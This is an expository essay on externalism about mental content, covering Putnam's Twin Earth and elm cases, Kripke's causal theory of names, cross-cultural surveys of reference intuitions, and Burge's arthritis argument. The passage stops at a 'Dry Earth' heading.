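# Externalism about meaning, belief and experience, and whether mental content needs a causal history

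## What it means for content to be fixed inside or outside a thinker

Externalism is the view that the state of a person's body and brain does not always determine what that person thinks. Internalists, by contrast, hold that two people with identical bodies and brains must have identical thoughts. The modern debate began in 1975, when Hilary Putnam argued that what speakers mean by a word such as "water" depends partly on the stuff in the rivers and taps around them. In 1979 Tyler Burge extended this conclusion to beliefs and argued that they also depend on how other people talk. In the 1990s Fred Dretske applied externalism to experience, arguing that how an experience feels depends on evolutionary history.

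Wittgenstein had earlier defended a related view, that nobody can mean something by a sign without a shared custom of using it. Externalism became the majority opinion, if only just, after Putnam and Burge. Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 51.1% accepted or leaned toward externalism about mental content and 19.9% internalism. Another 28.8% chose "other", which may suggest that many of them found the question badly put.

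### Content, vehicle, extension and phenomenal character

Suppose a note on the kitchen table reads "We are out of milk." Its content is that the household is out of milk. Its vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content, is the ink on the paper. A text message would carry the same content in a different vehicle. One vehicle can also carry different contents, as when the letters "gift" on a label mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German one. Beliefs, desires, hopes and fears, which philosophers call propositional attitudes, have content too. A man's belief that the household is out of milk has the same content as the note, and on most accounts its vehicle is some state of his brain.

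The extension of a word is the set of things it is true of. The extension of "dog" includes every dog, even those no speaker has met, and excludes a wolf that everybody in the village mistakes for a dog. Phrases with the same extension can differ in content. "The tallest person in the room" and "the person by the window" may pick out the same woman but describe her differently. Much of the case for externalism instead infers a difference in content from a difference in extension.

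Phenomenal character is what it is like to have an experience, for instance how sour a lemon tastes to the person biting it. A man with a numb tongue can believe the lemon is sour without tasting its sourness. Philosophers disagree about whether phenomenal character is a kind of content. Most defenders of phenomenal externalism, the view that two internally identical beings can differ in phenomenal character, think it is.

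### Supervenience

Philosophers use the notion of supervenience to make precise the vague idea that the inside "settles" the mind. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another set, B, when no two cases can differ in A without differing in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo*, matching every molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same shape and weight as the original, because those properties supervene on the molecules. But the copy is a forgery and the original is not, so being a genuine El Greco does not supervene on the molecules in the canvas.

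If content supervenes on the brain, then the same brain state guarantees the same content, but two people with quite different brains can still both believe that the milk has run out. Supervenience also explains nothing by itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* describes it as a pattern of covariation, and records an old worry that such a pattern may be only a sign that one thing determines another, not the determination itself. Still, if the inside of the head did determine content, content would supervene on it. So a single possible pair of duplicates who think differently is enough to refute the internalist, although finding duplicates who think alike, however many, would not show that the brain explains their thoughts.

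Weak supervenience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* defines it, covers only comparisons between individuals in the same possible world (one complete way things might have been). Strong supervenience also covers comparisons across worlds. Burge compares a patient with that same patient as he would have been among people who talked differently, which is a comparison across worlds. His argument therefore applies to internalists only if they are making the strong claim, which they normally are.

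An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings or past. A coin's mass is intrinsic, and its being in someone's pocket is not. An intrinsic duplicate of a person is a being exactly like that person inside the skin. Now write I(x) for all the intrinsic properties of a thinker x, and C(x) for the contents of all x's thoughts. The two positions are then:

- Internalism: for all possible thinkers x and y, if I(x) = I(y), then C(x) = C(y).
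- Externalism: for some possible thinkers x and y, I(x) = I(y) and C(x) ≠ C(y).

A thinker's mental content is narrow if all intrinsic duplicates of the thinker must share it, and wide if they can differ in it. Externalists need to hold only that some content is wide, so they can accept that much other content is narrow. Philosophers dispute whether there is any narrow content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* notes.

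Whether content is fixed inside or outside the thinker doesn't settle whether the mind is physical. Gertler finds all four combinations of views among well-known philosophers. Descartes was an internalist and a dualist (he took the mind to be an immaterial soul), while Jerry Fodor was for a time an internalist and a materialist. Putnam and Dretske were externalists and materialists, and Burge is an externalist who leans toward dualism. A materialist who becomes an externalist gives up the claim that content supervenes on the physical state of the body, but can still hold that it supervenes on the body together with its physical surroundings and history.

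### Surroundings, community and past

A content is wide if facts inside the thinker don't determine it, but this definition leaves open what else does. The literature is often loose on this point. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* uses the phrase "causal interaction with the natural and social world", which covers several different things. One is the thinker's present physical surroundings, such as which liquid is in the glass. Another is the linguistic community, meaning the people whose use of a word the thinker treats as the standard. A third is the past, which might be the thinker's own (how she learned the word), her species' (what natural selection shaped her senses to do) or the word's (which things speakers first used it for).

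What an ordinary object is can depend separately on its present surroundings, on social institutions, or on its history. If a planet is defined as a body that orbits a star, it stops being a planet when it is thrown out of its orbit, whatever its history. A banknote stops being money on the day the state withdraws it, even though the paper hasn't changed. A forged El Greco is a forgery because of who painted it, wherever it hangs now.

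The well-known thought experiments do not always separate a thinker's present surroundings from her past. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, is a different chemical compound. Its inhabitants are surrounded by that liquid now, but they also learned the word "water" from it, so the story alone cannot show whether the present or the past determines what they mean. Donald Davidson, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), emphasized the past. He imagined that an Earth speaker and her twin have changed places, and that each looks at a glass and says "here's a glass of water". He held that both are wrong, which makes sense only if the liquid a speaker learned the word from matters more than the liquid in front of her. Burge similarly held that the contents of a person's thoughts would not typically change at once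 after a sudden switch of planets.

Present surroundings matter more directly to thoughts about *this* or *that*. According to Gareth Evans and John McDowell, a thought such as "this is my cat" requires a continuing informational link to the cat, and if there is no cat, the person only seems to have had a thought. Burge isolates the community's role by keeping his patient's bodily history the same and changing only how the people around him use the word "arthritis".

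A duplicate can share any one of the factors with the original and lack the others. Ana, for example, is an English speaker who has spent her whole life on Earth.

| Duplicate of Ana | Present surroundings | Community | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A being that formed by chance a minute ago on Earth, in a country where "water" is the word for any clear drink | Shared | Not shared | Not shared |
| A being that formed by chance a minute ago on Twin Earth, in a settlement of Ana's fellow English speakers | Not shared | Shared | Not shared |
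| Ana as she would be today if someone had carried her, asleep, to a Twin Earth town last night | Not shared | Not shared | Shared, up to last night |

The chance-formed beings are versions of Swampman, Davidson's imagined duplicate without a past. The one in the English-speaking settlement is the most doubtful case in the table. It counts as a member of the community only if membership requires no more than being among the speakers and ready to accept their corrections. Someone who thinks membership requires learning will answer that every member must have a past, so no chance-formed being could be one.

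Internalists have often denied that a thinker's past fixes the content of her thoughts, just as they deny that her surroundings do. Gary Bartlett's collection of standard definitions includes one by Jaegwon Kim from 1982, on which psychological states supervene on an organism's "synchronous internal physical state". "Synchronous" means at the same moment. On Kim's formula, the state of Ana's brain last year makes no difference to what she thinks now, except through the traces it has left, even though that brain state was inside her skin. So "outside", in this debate, covers a thinker's past as well as her surroundings.

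### Why a thought can depend on the outside and still be in the head

Putnam's slogan that meanings "ain't in the head" does not follow from his argument if taken literally, as Davidson explained with the example of sunburn. Two patches of skin can be exactly alike even though the sun burned one and a lamp burned the other. Only the first is sunburned, because a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. The sunburn is still on the skin, even though the sun individuates it, or makes it the kind of condition it is.

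Davidson thought the mistake comes from confusing things with descriptions of them. His paternal grandfather could have lived and died without a grandson, but nobody could correctly describe him as Davidson's grandfather unless Davidson existed. In the same way, a belief may be a state of the brain even though describing it as the belief that water is wet refers to water.

Burge does not accept this last step. He argues that the same thought event could not have had a different content, but the brain event could have occurred unchanged in a different environment, so the two are not identical. Davidson accepts the premise about content but rejects the conclusion. He holds that when twins think different things, there are two events with different causal histories, however similar the twins' brains are. Burge and Davidson disagree about what a thought is, but neither view requires thoughts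 to be located outside the body.

The extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998, is separate from externalism about content. It holds that the vehicles of thought themselves extend beyond the body, so that a forgetful man's notebook might hold one of his beliefs. Chalmers combines this thesis with internalism about content.

### The trouble with "internal"

So far the skin has served as the boundary of the thinker. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, argued that this is the wrong boundary. If internalism is the claim that thoughts supervene on the physical state inside the skin, then Descartes, the standard example of an internalist, counts as an externalist, because the thoughts of an immaterial soul need not supervene on anything in the body.

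Her other case concerns two patients in 1750, before anyone knew which bacterium causes meningitis. One, on Earth, has meningitis, while the other, on Twin Earth, has a disease with the same symptoms and name but caused by a different bacterium. Anyone who agrees with Putnam about "water" should agree that the patients mean different diseases by "meningitis", but here the difference is inside their bodies. Gertler also supposed that each bacterium first appeared in these very patients, so that nothing outside the skin need differ. Putnam's own twins were never exact duplicates either, since human bodies contain a lot of water, but almost nobody has thought that this ruins his argument.

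Farkas concluded that the twins need to share only how things seem to them. If someone swapped them overnight, neither would notice, whereas a person who woke up on Mars would. On her account, internalists hold that people whose situations are indistinguishable in this way must be in the same mental states, and externalists deny it. McGinn, in *Externalism Re-Formulated*, reaches a similar position by rejecting the alternatives. He points out that if humans had their brains in their chests, content could fail to be "in the head" without externalism being true. Numbers may also help to fix what a mathematical thought is about, although they are not at any distance from the thinker. He takes externalism to be the view that the phenomenology of a mental state (how it feels from within) does not wholly fix its content.

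This way of drawing the line gets Descartes and the meningitis patients right, but Gertler objects that it makes externalism incompatible, by definition, with privileged access, the special authority people have about their own thoughts. Most externalists think the two are compatible. It also makes phenomenal externalism incoherent. If "internal" just means how things seem, we can't coherently ask whether how things seem depends on something outside, which is the question Dretske was asking. McGinn's formula has the same problem.

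Gertler also tried other definitions. One counts a property as intrinsic if having it does not require the existence of any concrete thing wholly distinct from the thinker. This sorts the familiar positions correctly but does not help settle where the thinker ends. She concludes that "externalism" names no single thesis and that philosophers should argue about more definite questions, such as whether the contents of thought supervene on the physical properties inside the skin. That question sets aside Descartes's view, but the duplicates in Putnam's, Burge's and Dretske's thought experiments can help answer it, if we ignore differences in the water in their bodies. In what follows, "intrinsic" refers to physical properties inside the skin.

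## Putnam's argument that meaning is not in the head

Philosophers of language had long taken two claims about meaning for granted. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, argued that the two cannot both be true:

- Assumption I: knowing the meaning of a word is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state.
- Assumption II: the meaning of a word determines its extension, so words with the same meaning must be true of the same things.

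"Meaning" here is what logicians call intension, roughly the concept that goes with a word. Phrases with the same extension can differ in intension. For example, "the tallest person in the room" and "the person by the window" may pick out the same person through different concepts. Philosophers assumed that phrases with the same intension could not differ in extension, and Putnam remarked that none of them had ever argued for this.

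Assumption I is interesting only if "psychological state" has a restricted sense. Jealousy is a psychological state in the ordinary sense, but a man can't be jealous of his neighbor unless he has a neighbor. Putnam called such states wide. A narrow psychological state is one that a person could be in even if nothing else existed, and Putnam thought that the tradition had always taken knowing a meaning to be a narrow state. Now take any two speakers who are in exactly the same narrow state, and any word that both of them use:

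1. By Assumption I, knowing what the word means is part of that state. So whatever meaning the first speaker knows the word to have, the second speaker knows it to have too.
2. By Assumption II, a word with the same meaning has the same extension.
3. So the word is true of the same things for both speakers.

Together, the two assumptions imply that narrow psychological state determines extension. This follows even for someone like Gottlob Frege, who held that meanings are abstract rather than mental objects, because he still took grasping a meaning to be an act of an individual mind. To refute the pair of assumptions, Putnam needed only two speakers in the same narrow state whose words are true of different things.

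### Water, aluminum and elms

Putnam first imagines two speakers in 1750. Oscar₁ is an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and Oscar₂ is his counterpart on Twin Earth, where the water-like liquid has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The two can be exactly alike in their feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. According to Putnam, Oscar₁'s word "water" still applies to H₂O and not to XYZ, while Oscar₂'s applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.

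The date matters because someone who has learned some chemistry may think of water as H₂O, which would make him psychologically different from his twin. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the formulas or could have told the liquids apart, so the difference in extension comes from the liquids themselves, not from what Oscar₁ or anyone else knew.

Putnam's second example depends on some speakers knowing more than others. On this version of Twin Earth, pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which is called "aluminum", while aluminum is called "molybdenum". Putnam supposed that ordinary speakers can't tell the two metals apart, though he admitted that he didn't know whether this was true. A metallurgist on either planet could easily distinguish them. Each community therefore has the information needed to separate the two extensions, but the typical speaker doesn't.

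The third example involves little science fiction. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of each was the same, something like "common deciduous tree". But if he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong, so his word "elm" was true of elms and not of beeches. An objector might reply that there was still a difference in his head, since he knew that one kind of tree is called "elm" and the other "beech". Putnam therefore imagined a molecule-for-molecule twin on a planet where the two words are swapped. The twin thinks the same sentences but means beech when he says "elm".

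### The "same liquid" relation

Putnam holds that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, even though everyone would have called XYZ water. His argument starts from how people teach the word. Someone points to a glass and says "this is water", assuming that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what people around her call "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, she will take back what she said. Otherwise, she has set a standard by which something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass.

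Putnam wrote this relation as "same<sub>L</sub>". Two samples stand in it when both are liquids and share their important physical properties, normally their composition and structure. Scientists may take centuries to find out whether two samples are related in this way. So a traveler from Earth who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect. When chemists later became able to detect it, they learned something about water without changing what the word meant.

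The teacher's "this" can be understood in two ways once we consider other possible worlds:

1. For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we would be pointing to in W.
2. For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the stuff we point to in the actual world.

On the first reading, a world with XYZ in its lakes is a world where water is XYZ, while on the second it is a world with no water in its lakes. Putnam held that speakers intend the second. Saul Kripke called such a word "rigid", meaning that it picks out the same thing in every possible world in which it picks out anything. If water is in fact H₂O, then there is no possible world where it is something else, even though people had to discover its composition by experiment. Putnam made the same point by comparing "water" with "here" and "I",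 since "water" is true of whatever resembles, in the right way, the water around *here*.

### The division of linguistic labor

The same-liquid relation explains the case of water, but Putnam needed something else for elms and aluminum, where speakers rely on one another. He called this reliance the division of linguistic labor. Many people wear gold rings and some sell them, but only a few can tell whether a ring really is gold. The rest can use the word "gold" without knowing the test, because they can go to an expert when in doubt. Putnam conjectured that every language has some words that work this way. He thought philosophers had pictured words as tools like hammers, which one person can use alone, when many are more like steamships, which take several people to operate.

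A speaker must still know something about what a word refers to. Putnam imagined someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. There would be no use in talking to him about tigers, and other speakers would say that he hasn't learned the word. Each speaker must have a stereotype, a conventional idea of what a normal member of the kind is like. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, even though an albino tiger is still a tiger. How much a speaker has to know varies from word to word and from culture to culture. English speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards, but they don't have to be able to tell elms from beeches.

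### Putnam's components of meaning

Having rejected the old picture, Putnam proposed to describe the meaning of a word as a list, or "vector", of components. There should be at least four of them. For "water" on the two planets they are:

| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers (grammatical category) | Mass noun, concrete | Mass noun, concrete |
| Semantic markers (very general, hard-to-revise classification) | Natural kind, liquid | Natural kind, liquid |
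| Stereotype | Colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | Colorless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching |
| Extension | H₂O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

Only the first three components describe what an individual speaker has mastered. Listing "H₂O" as the last component doesn't imply that the speaker, or anyone in 1750, knew any chemistry.

Putnam keeps Assumption II and gives up Assumption I. A difference in extension is now a difference in meaning, because extension is one component of meaning. He acknowledged that this is partly a choice. One could instead identify meaning with the concept, as David Lewis did, and say that "water" has the same meaning on both planets but different extensions. Everyone says this about "I", which both twins understand in the same way although each uses it for himself, and two-dimensional semantics later developed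 the idea into a theory. Putnam objected that this gives the wrong result for "elm". If people on Twin Earth have switched the words "elm" and "beech", we would naturally say that their "elm" means beech, not that it means the same as our "elm" but is true of different trees.

The thought experiments, if they work, show that the two assumptions can't both be true. The slogan that meanings aren't in the head follows only if we also decide to count extension as part of meaning. One odd result of that decision is that a man who speaks English and German may know both "beech" and "Buche" without realizing that they name the same tree, and on Putnam's account he then knows two exact synonyms without knowing that they are synonyms. Putnam described the twins as being in the same psychological state throughout, which Burge's arthritis case later challenged.

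### Kripke's chain of users

Kripke had reached similar conclusions by considering proper names. He argued against descriptivists, who hold that each speaker associates a description with a name and that the name refers to whoever fits the description uniquely or best. One of his objections, which Holton (2005) calls the Paucity of Information Argument, is that speakers often know too little. Many people who have heard of the physicist Richard Feynman couldn't say anything about him that isn't equally true of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, yet they refer to Feynman when they use his name.

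Another objection to descriptivism is that what speakers believe about a name's bearer may be false. Most people who know of Kurt Gödel have heard only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that an unknown man named Schmidt really did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Descriptivism implies that, in this case, people who say "Gödel" are talking about Schmidt, which Kripke thought was obviously false.

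His alternative, in *Naming and Necessity*, is that a name begins with a kind of baptism, in which someone introduces it for a particular person or thing, perhaps by pointing. Others learn the name from those who were there and pass it on, forming a chain of users. Each new user must intend to use the name for whatever the previous user used it for. A man who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark lacks this intention, so he starts a new chain. A user who has it can forget whom he got the name from, be wrong about nearly everything else, and still refer to the person originally named.

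Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, counts this as one of several mechanisms that connect words with things, and says that serious investigation of them began only recently. This mechanism matters for externalism because it makes reference depend on the past. Suppose two women grew up in different villages, and each heard as a child that Anna Berger had been a good doctor. Each village had its own Anna Berger, and both died long ago. The women now live in the same town and, by chance, are exactly alike internally. On Kripke's account, each still refers to the doctor from her own village. The difference comes from how each woman acquired the name, since nothing in their present surroundings explains it.

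Putnam regarded Kripke's chain as a special case of social cooperation, in which speakers depend on earlier speakers instead of on experts. The chain also extends to words for kinds. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) describes a version in which people fix such a word's reference when they first apply it to samples, and probably again in later "groundings", when they apply it to new samples. Later groundings would help with a problem that Gareth Evans raised. "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, and Europeans attached it to the island by mistake. If the baptism settled the name's reference, we would still be talking about the mainland. Kripke answered that speakers' present intention to talk about the island overrides the older link to the mainland. This seems right, but it means that later events in a word's history can outweigh the first.

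### Could "water" have covered both liquids?

Much of the resistance to Twin Earth comes from people who feel that both Oscars meant the clear stuff in the lakes. Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, defends this reaction. He argues that if each thinker intends only the liquid that he finds indistinguishable by taste, look and use, they have the same thing in mind, and the chemistry is irrelevant. He also asks for an argument that a single natural kind can't have different chemical compositions in different places.

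Putnam had conceded part of this. The word "jade" applies to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If H₂O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, he said, there would have been two kinds of water. If the stuff in our lakes had been a jumble with no common structure, its superficial properties would have determined what counts as water. But almost all our samples do share a structure, and he thought this was enough to exclude XYZ.

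Whether it is enough depends on the same-liquid relation, and Putnam needs a premise about that relation that his account of reference doesn't supply. Discussing a related argument, Haukioja calls the claim that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure an "independent, non-trivial essentialist premiss". One can accept everything Putnam says about pointing at samples and still ask why molecules should matter more than taste. Putnam said that importance depends on our interests, and that we may sometimes call XYZ "water" if we are using it as water. He later distanced himself from Kripke's views about essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without those views he can't support his own judgment about Twin Earth.

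Putnam had another argument, which relies on what speakers would accept rather than on essences. Suppose Archimedes had classed a piece of metal as gold, and modern chemists could show that it isn't. If we melted it in front of him, he might see it separate into two metals, as his other gold never did, and we could explain why. Putnam thought he would surely agree that it had never been gold. If so, Archimedes was using his word for whatever had the same nature as his samples, rather than for whatever passed his tests. This is a reasonable argument, but it rests on a guess about what Archimedes would have said, and Putnam admitted that we can't be certain how ancient Greek words worked. It is also possible that Archimedes' word was unsettled on the point until somebody had to decide.

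None of this affects Putnam's elm example, since nobody thinks that "elm" covers beeches whenever the speaker can't tell the two trees apart. Jacquette's suggestion that the twins mean the same indistinguishable stuff is tempting for "water" because no one in 1750 could distinguish the two liquids. The case that other people help to fix what a speaker means is therefore stronger than the case that undiscovered chemistry does.

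The elm example also answers the objection that the water in the twins' bodies keeps them from being exact duplicates, since people have no elm wood in them. Putnam said that his stories did not depend on exact duplicates, and his argument requires only that the twins match in narrow psychological state. The difference in their bodies would also do little to help an internalist. She thinks meaning depends on the speaker's concepts and beliefs, and the formula of the liquid in his blood is neither.

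### What people say when asked

Kripke and Putnam appealed to what any competent speaker would say about their cases. In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) tested speakers' judgments about such cases. After exclusions, the sample was 31 Western students at Rutgers University in the United States and 41 Chinese students at the University of Hong Kong, all fluent in English. Each student read two stories modeled on Kripke's Gödel case and two on his Jonah case. Kripke had argued that "Jonah", the name of the biblical prophet, could refer to a real man even if no prophet was ever inside a fish.

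In one of the Gödel stories, a man named John has heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem, and the proof is really Schmidt's. The students had to say whether John, when he uses the name "Gödel", is talking about the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic or the person who got hold of the manuscript and claimed credit. The second answer agrees with Kripke and scored one point, so each student could score up to two on each pair of stories:

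| Average score out of 2 | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 | 1.32 |

The difference was statistically significant on the Gödel stories but not on the Jonah stories. Machery and colleagues emphasized the gap between the two groups, but it is also remarkable that the American students gave the supposedly obvious answer only about 57% of the time. Replications have on the whole confirmed the difference between Western and East Asian participants on Gödel stories, and in them, too, little more than half of the Western answers agree with Kripke.

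One reply is that the question may be ambiguous, because "talking about" can refer to the person John has in mind or to the person his word stands for. Later surveys that tried to remove the ambiguity still found a difference between the groups. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, points out that the Gödel story is only one of Kripke's many arguments against descriptivism. The Jonah results fit this reply fairly well, since both groups leaned toward Kripke's answer there. But the experimenters suggested that people may instead just be reluctant to say that a speaker is talking about nobody.

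In *The Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt and Porot (2018) argue that experimenters should test how people use names instead of what they think about reference, because a person can use names well and still have poor opinions about how they work. They had participants produce uses of a name themselves, and they report that the results count decisively against classical description theories. This seems to be better evidence, because a theory of reference is meant to explain usage.

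In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery and colleagues replied that most of the earlier criticism by Devitt and others missed their point. They were concerned with philosophers who use a theory of reference as a premise for some further conclusion. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues recommend giving up such arguments because judgments about reference vary between cultures and between individuals within a culture.

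Surveys on words for kinds bear more directly on Twin Earth. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2017), in work later published as *Water is and is not H2O* (2019), found that people use two conflicting criteria to classify things, one of them based on deep causal properties, and do not simply deny that the Twin Earth liquid is water. Context affects which way they classify a thing. The researchers extended these findings to genetically modified organisms and to graduate students at elite universities. In three further experiments, reported in *Reports from Twin Earth*, Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä (2019) found that both appearance and underlying nature affect people's judgments. The judgments were also a matter of degree, depending on how similar a new sample was to familiar ones. The researchers conclude that these results are a problem for both traditional internalist and traditional externalist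 theories.

Putnam could accept some of this, because he allowed that words like "water" have several senses. He was probably wrong to call the purely superficial sense "extremely deviant", if ordinary people use it so readily. But externalists don't need everyone to agree with Putnam, or anyone to agree with him all the time. If XYZ isn't water in one sense of "water", then the twins' words have different extensions in that sense. And if half of all speakers use names as Kripke described, then for those speakers what a name refers to depends on its history. This defense works only if the varied answers reflect differences in how people use words. They might instead show that people, philosophers included, are unreliable judges of such strange cases, in which case Twin Earth would be weak evidence for either side.

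## From the meaning of words to the content of beliefs

Putnam drew his conclusion only about words and took the twins to think alike. Colin McGinn, in 1977, and Burge, in 1979, saw that this is hard to sustain, because we report what people think in the same words that they use to say it. If Oscar₁ says "water is wet" and means it, we report that he believes that water is wet. The step from words to beliefs then goes as follows:

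1. The sentence "water is wet" has one meaning when Oscar₁ says it and another when Oscar₂ does.
2. The content of a belief is the meaning of the sentence that follows "that" in a true report of the belief.
3. So the beliefs that the twins express with "water is wet" differ in content.
4. Beliefs with different contents are different beliefs, just as the belief that grass is green differs from the belief that snow is white.
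5. So the twins have different beliefs, although they are intrinsic duplicates.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about "that"-clauses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* presents this premise as a common view among philosophers, but everyday reports don't always fit it. A mother may say that her two-year-old thinks the pediatrician is going to vaccinate him, though the child has no idea what a vaccine is. We learn from her report what is about to happen to him, but only roughly how he thinks of it. So Burge had to show that "water", in reports about the twins, captures how they think and not just what they are thinking about.

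In *Other Bodies* (1982), Burge started from a case where a change outside the thinker makes no interesting difference to his mind. Alfred believes of an apple that it is wholesome, and he is right. If someone had replaced it with an apple that looked the same but was rotten inside, he would have been wrong. We needn't conclude that his state of mind would have been different, since he would have applied the same content to a different apple. Perhaps the twins also share a content and apply it to different liquids. Burge thought McGinn's argument left this possibility open, because McGinn had claimed only that the twins' beliefs concern different things.

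Burge used a substitution test to exclude it. Suppose Al believes that many masts are made of aluminum. Aluminum is the thirteenth element in the periodic table, but Al may not believe that many masts are made of the thirteenth element, since he may never have heard of the table. When swapping a word for another with the same extension can turn a true report into a false one, philosophers say that the word occurs obliquely. In that position it describes how the believer thinks of the thing. "Water" occurs obliquely in "Oscar₁ hopes that there is some water within twenty miles", because Oscar₁ has never heard of H₂O. Burge held that we can't truly report Oscar₂'s hopes with the word "water" and would need a new word, such as "twater".

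He gave two reasons. First, Oscar₂ has never come across water or met anyone who has, and no word on his planet means water, so it would be a mystery how he acquired the concept (the part of a content that a word like "water" expresses). Second, if Oscar₂ did think about water, many of his everyday beliefs would be false, such as the belief that there is water in his glass, even though he formed them as sensibly as Oscar₁ formed his. This second reason counts against saying that both twins think about H₂O, but it isn't enough to establish Burge's conclusion. Someone like Jacquette, who says that they both think of any liquid that looks and tastes a certain way, can also count both sets of beliefs as true.

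Putnam's comparison of "water" with "here" gave objectors another way to argue that the twins' thoughts are the same, because two people in different cities can both think "it is raining here" and arguably think the same thing. Burge replied that "water" is not like "here". If it meant "the same liquid as the stuff we call 'water' around here", then travelers from Earth who landed on Twin Earth and said "Water flows in that stream" would be right, because "here" would now refer to Twin Earth. Putnam himself said they would be wrong. Burge allowed that people may use words like "here" to introduce a term like "water", but he denied that such words remain part of its meaning.

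Only about half of the philosophers in the 2009 survey leaned toward externalism, so the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* exaggerates when it says that serious philosophers now rarely question Burge's view. Dierig (2025), in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*, still argues that Burge's argument from Twin Earth fails, although he thinks another argument from the same story succeeds.

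### The arthritis case

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, had by then also described a case that involves no hidden chemistry and no other planet. It has three stages:

1. A man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks that he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers, that stiff joints are a symptom of it, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also fears that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this can't be so, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he gives up his view and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
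2. Now imagine that the man had lived exactly the same life, up to the moment when he tells the doctor his fear, in a community with a different use of the word. There, doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In the imagined community, Burge argued, the man does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He probably has no beliefs about arthritis at all, since none of his words means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. His fear concerns a broader condition, which later writers call "tharthritis", and it may well be true.

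The man has the same illnesses, pains, brain states and habits of speech in both situations. He hears and says the same words at the same times, except for the doctor's reply. That difference is not essential because, as Burge remarked, we could suppose that the man drops dead as soon as he mentions his fear. The only essential difference is how other people use a word, and this changes what he believes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Burge thought he could have told similar stories about words for artifacts, colors, social roles and actions. If so, much of what anyone thinks depends on how their community uses words.

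The case separates the community's effect on belief from that of the physical surroundings, but not fully from that of the past. The man learned "arthritis" from casual conversation and reading, and in the imagined community the people he learned it from already used it more broadly. So someone could attribute the difference in his beliefs to how he learned the word rather than to how his neighbors use it today.

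### Whether the patient has the concept of arthritis

Tim Crane objects that the man's dispositions are the same in both situations, so there is no reason to say he has different concepts in them. In Crane's view, the man has the concept of tharthritis in both and lacks the concept of arthritis. His belief about his thigh was therefore true, and he only used the wrong word to express it. Åsa Wikforss takes a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Kent Bach adds that the man's odd inferences about the disease are evidence that he has a notion other than that of arthritis.

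Burge replied that we normally give people's words their standard meaning even when the speaker only partly understands them, and that speakers hold themselves to the conventions of their community. The visit to the doctor supports him, because the man concludes that he was wrong about his thigh. If he had meant tharthritis, he could have said that he and the doctor were using the word differently and that his thigh did have the condition he meant.

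Crane can answer that the man is equally ready to accept correction in both situations, so this readiness is just another disposition he has in both. That is true, but the standard he is ready to accept is different in each. Crane thinks the standard affects only the man's vocabulary, while Burge thinks it affects his beliefs. We could not settle this disagreement even with a complete list of the man's dispositions.

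Burge conceded that someone who incompletely understands a notion also has some other content, one that more or less captures his own understanding, and critics have used this concession against him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy infers from it that there is little motive to insist that the man has beliefs about arthritis too. But his belief about arthritis explains how he and the doctor can disagree about his thigh. A more serious difficulty is that Burge never made clear how much a person must understand to have the concept. Someone who thought that arthritis was a kind of fruit would presumably not have it, however willing he was to accept correction.

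Farkas (2003), in *Does Twin Earth Rest on a Mistake?*, raises a more general worry, using another of Burge's examples. A man whom she calls Sebastian sees small shadows on a surface. Cracks look the same to him, and he has no disposition to tell the two apart. In another possible life, he sees cracks on all the same occasions and never sees a shadow. Burge held that Sebastian would acquire the concept of a shadow in the first life and the concept of a crack in the second. Farkas replies that he would have a single concept, true of both. Otherwise, a person who happened to see only cracks less than half a centimeter deep would have a concept that excluded deeper ones, even if she had no interest in their depth.

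This seems right about Sebastian, and it counts against any view on which unnoticed features of our samples automatically enter our concepts. It has less force against the arthritis case, because other people restrict arthritis to the joints, and the man accepts this when they tell him. The restriction is not an accidental feature of the illnesses he has met.

### Dry Earth

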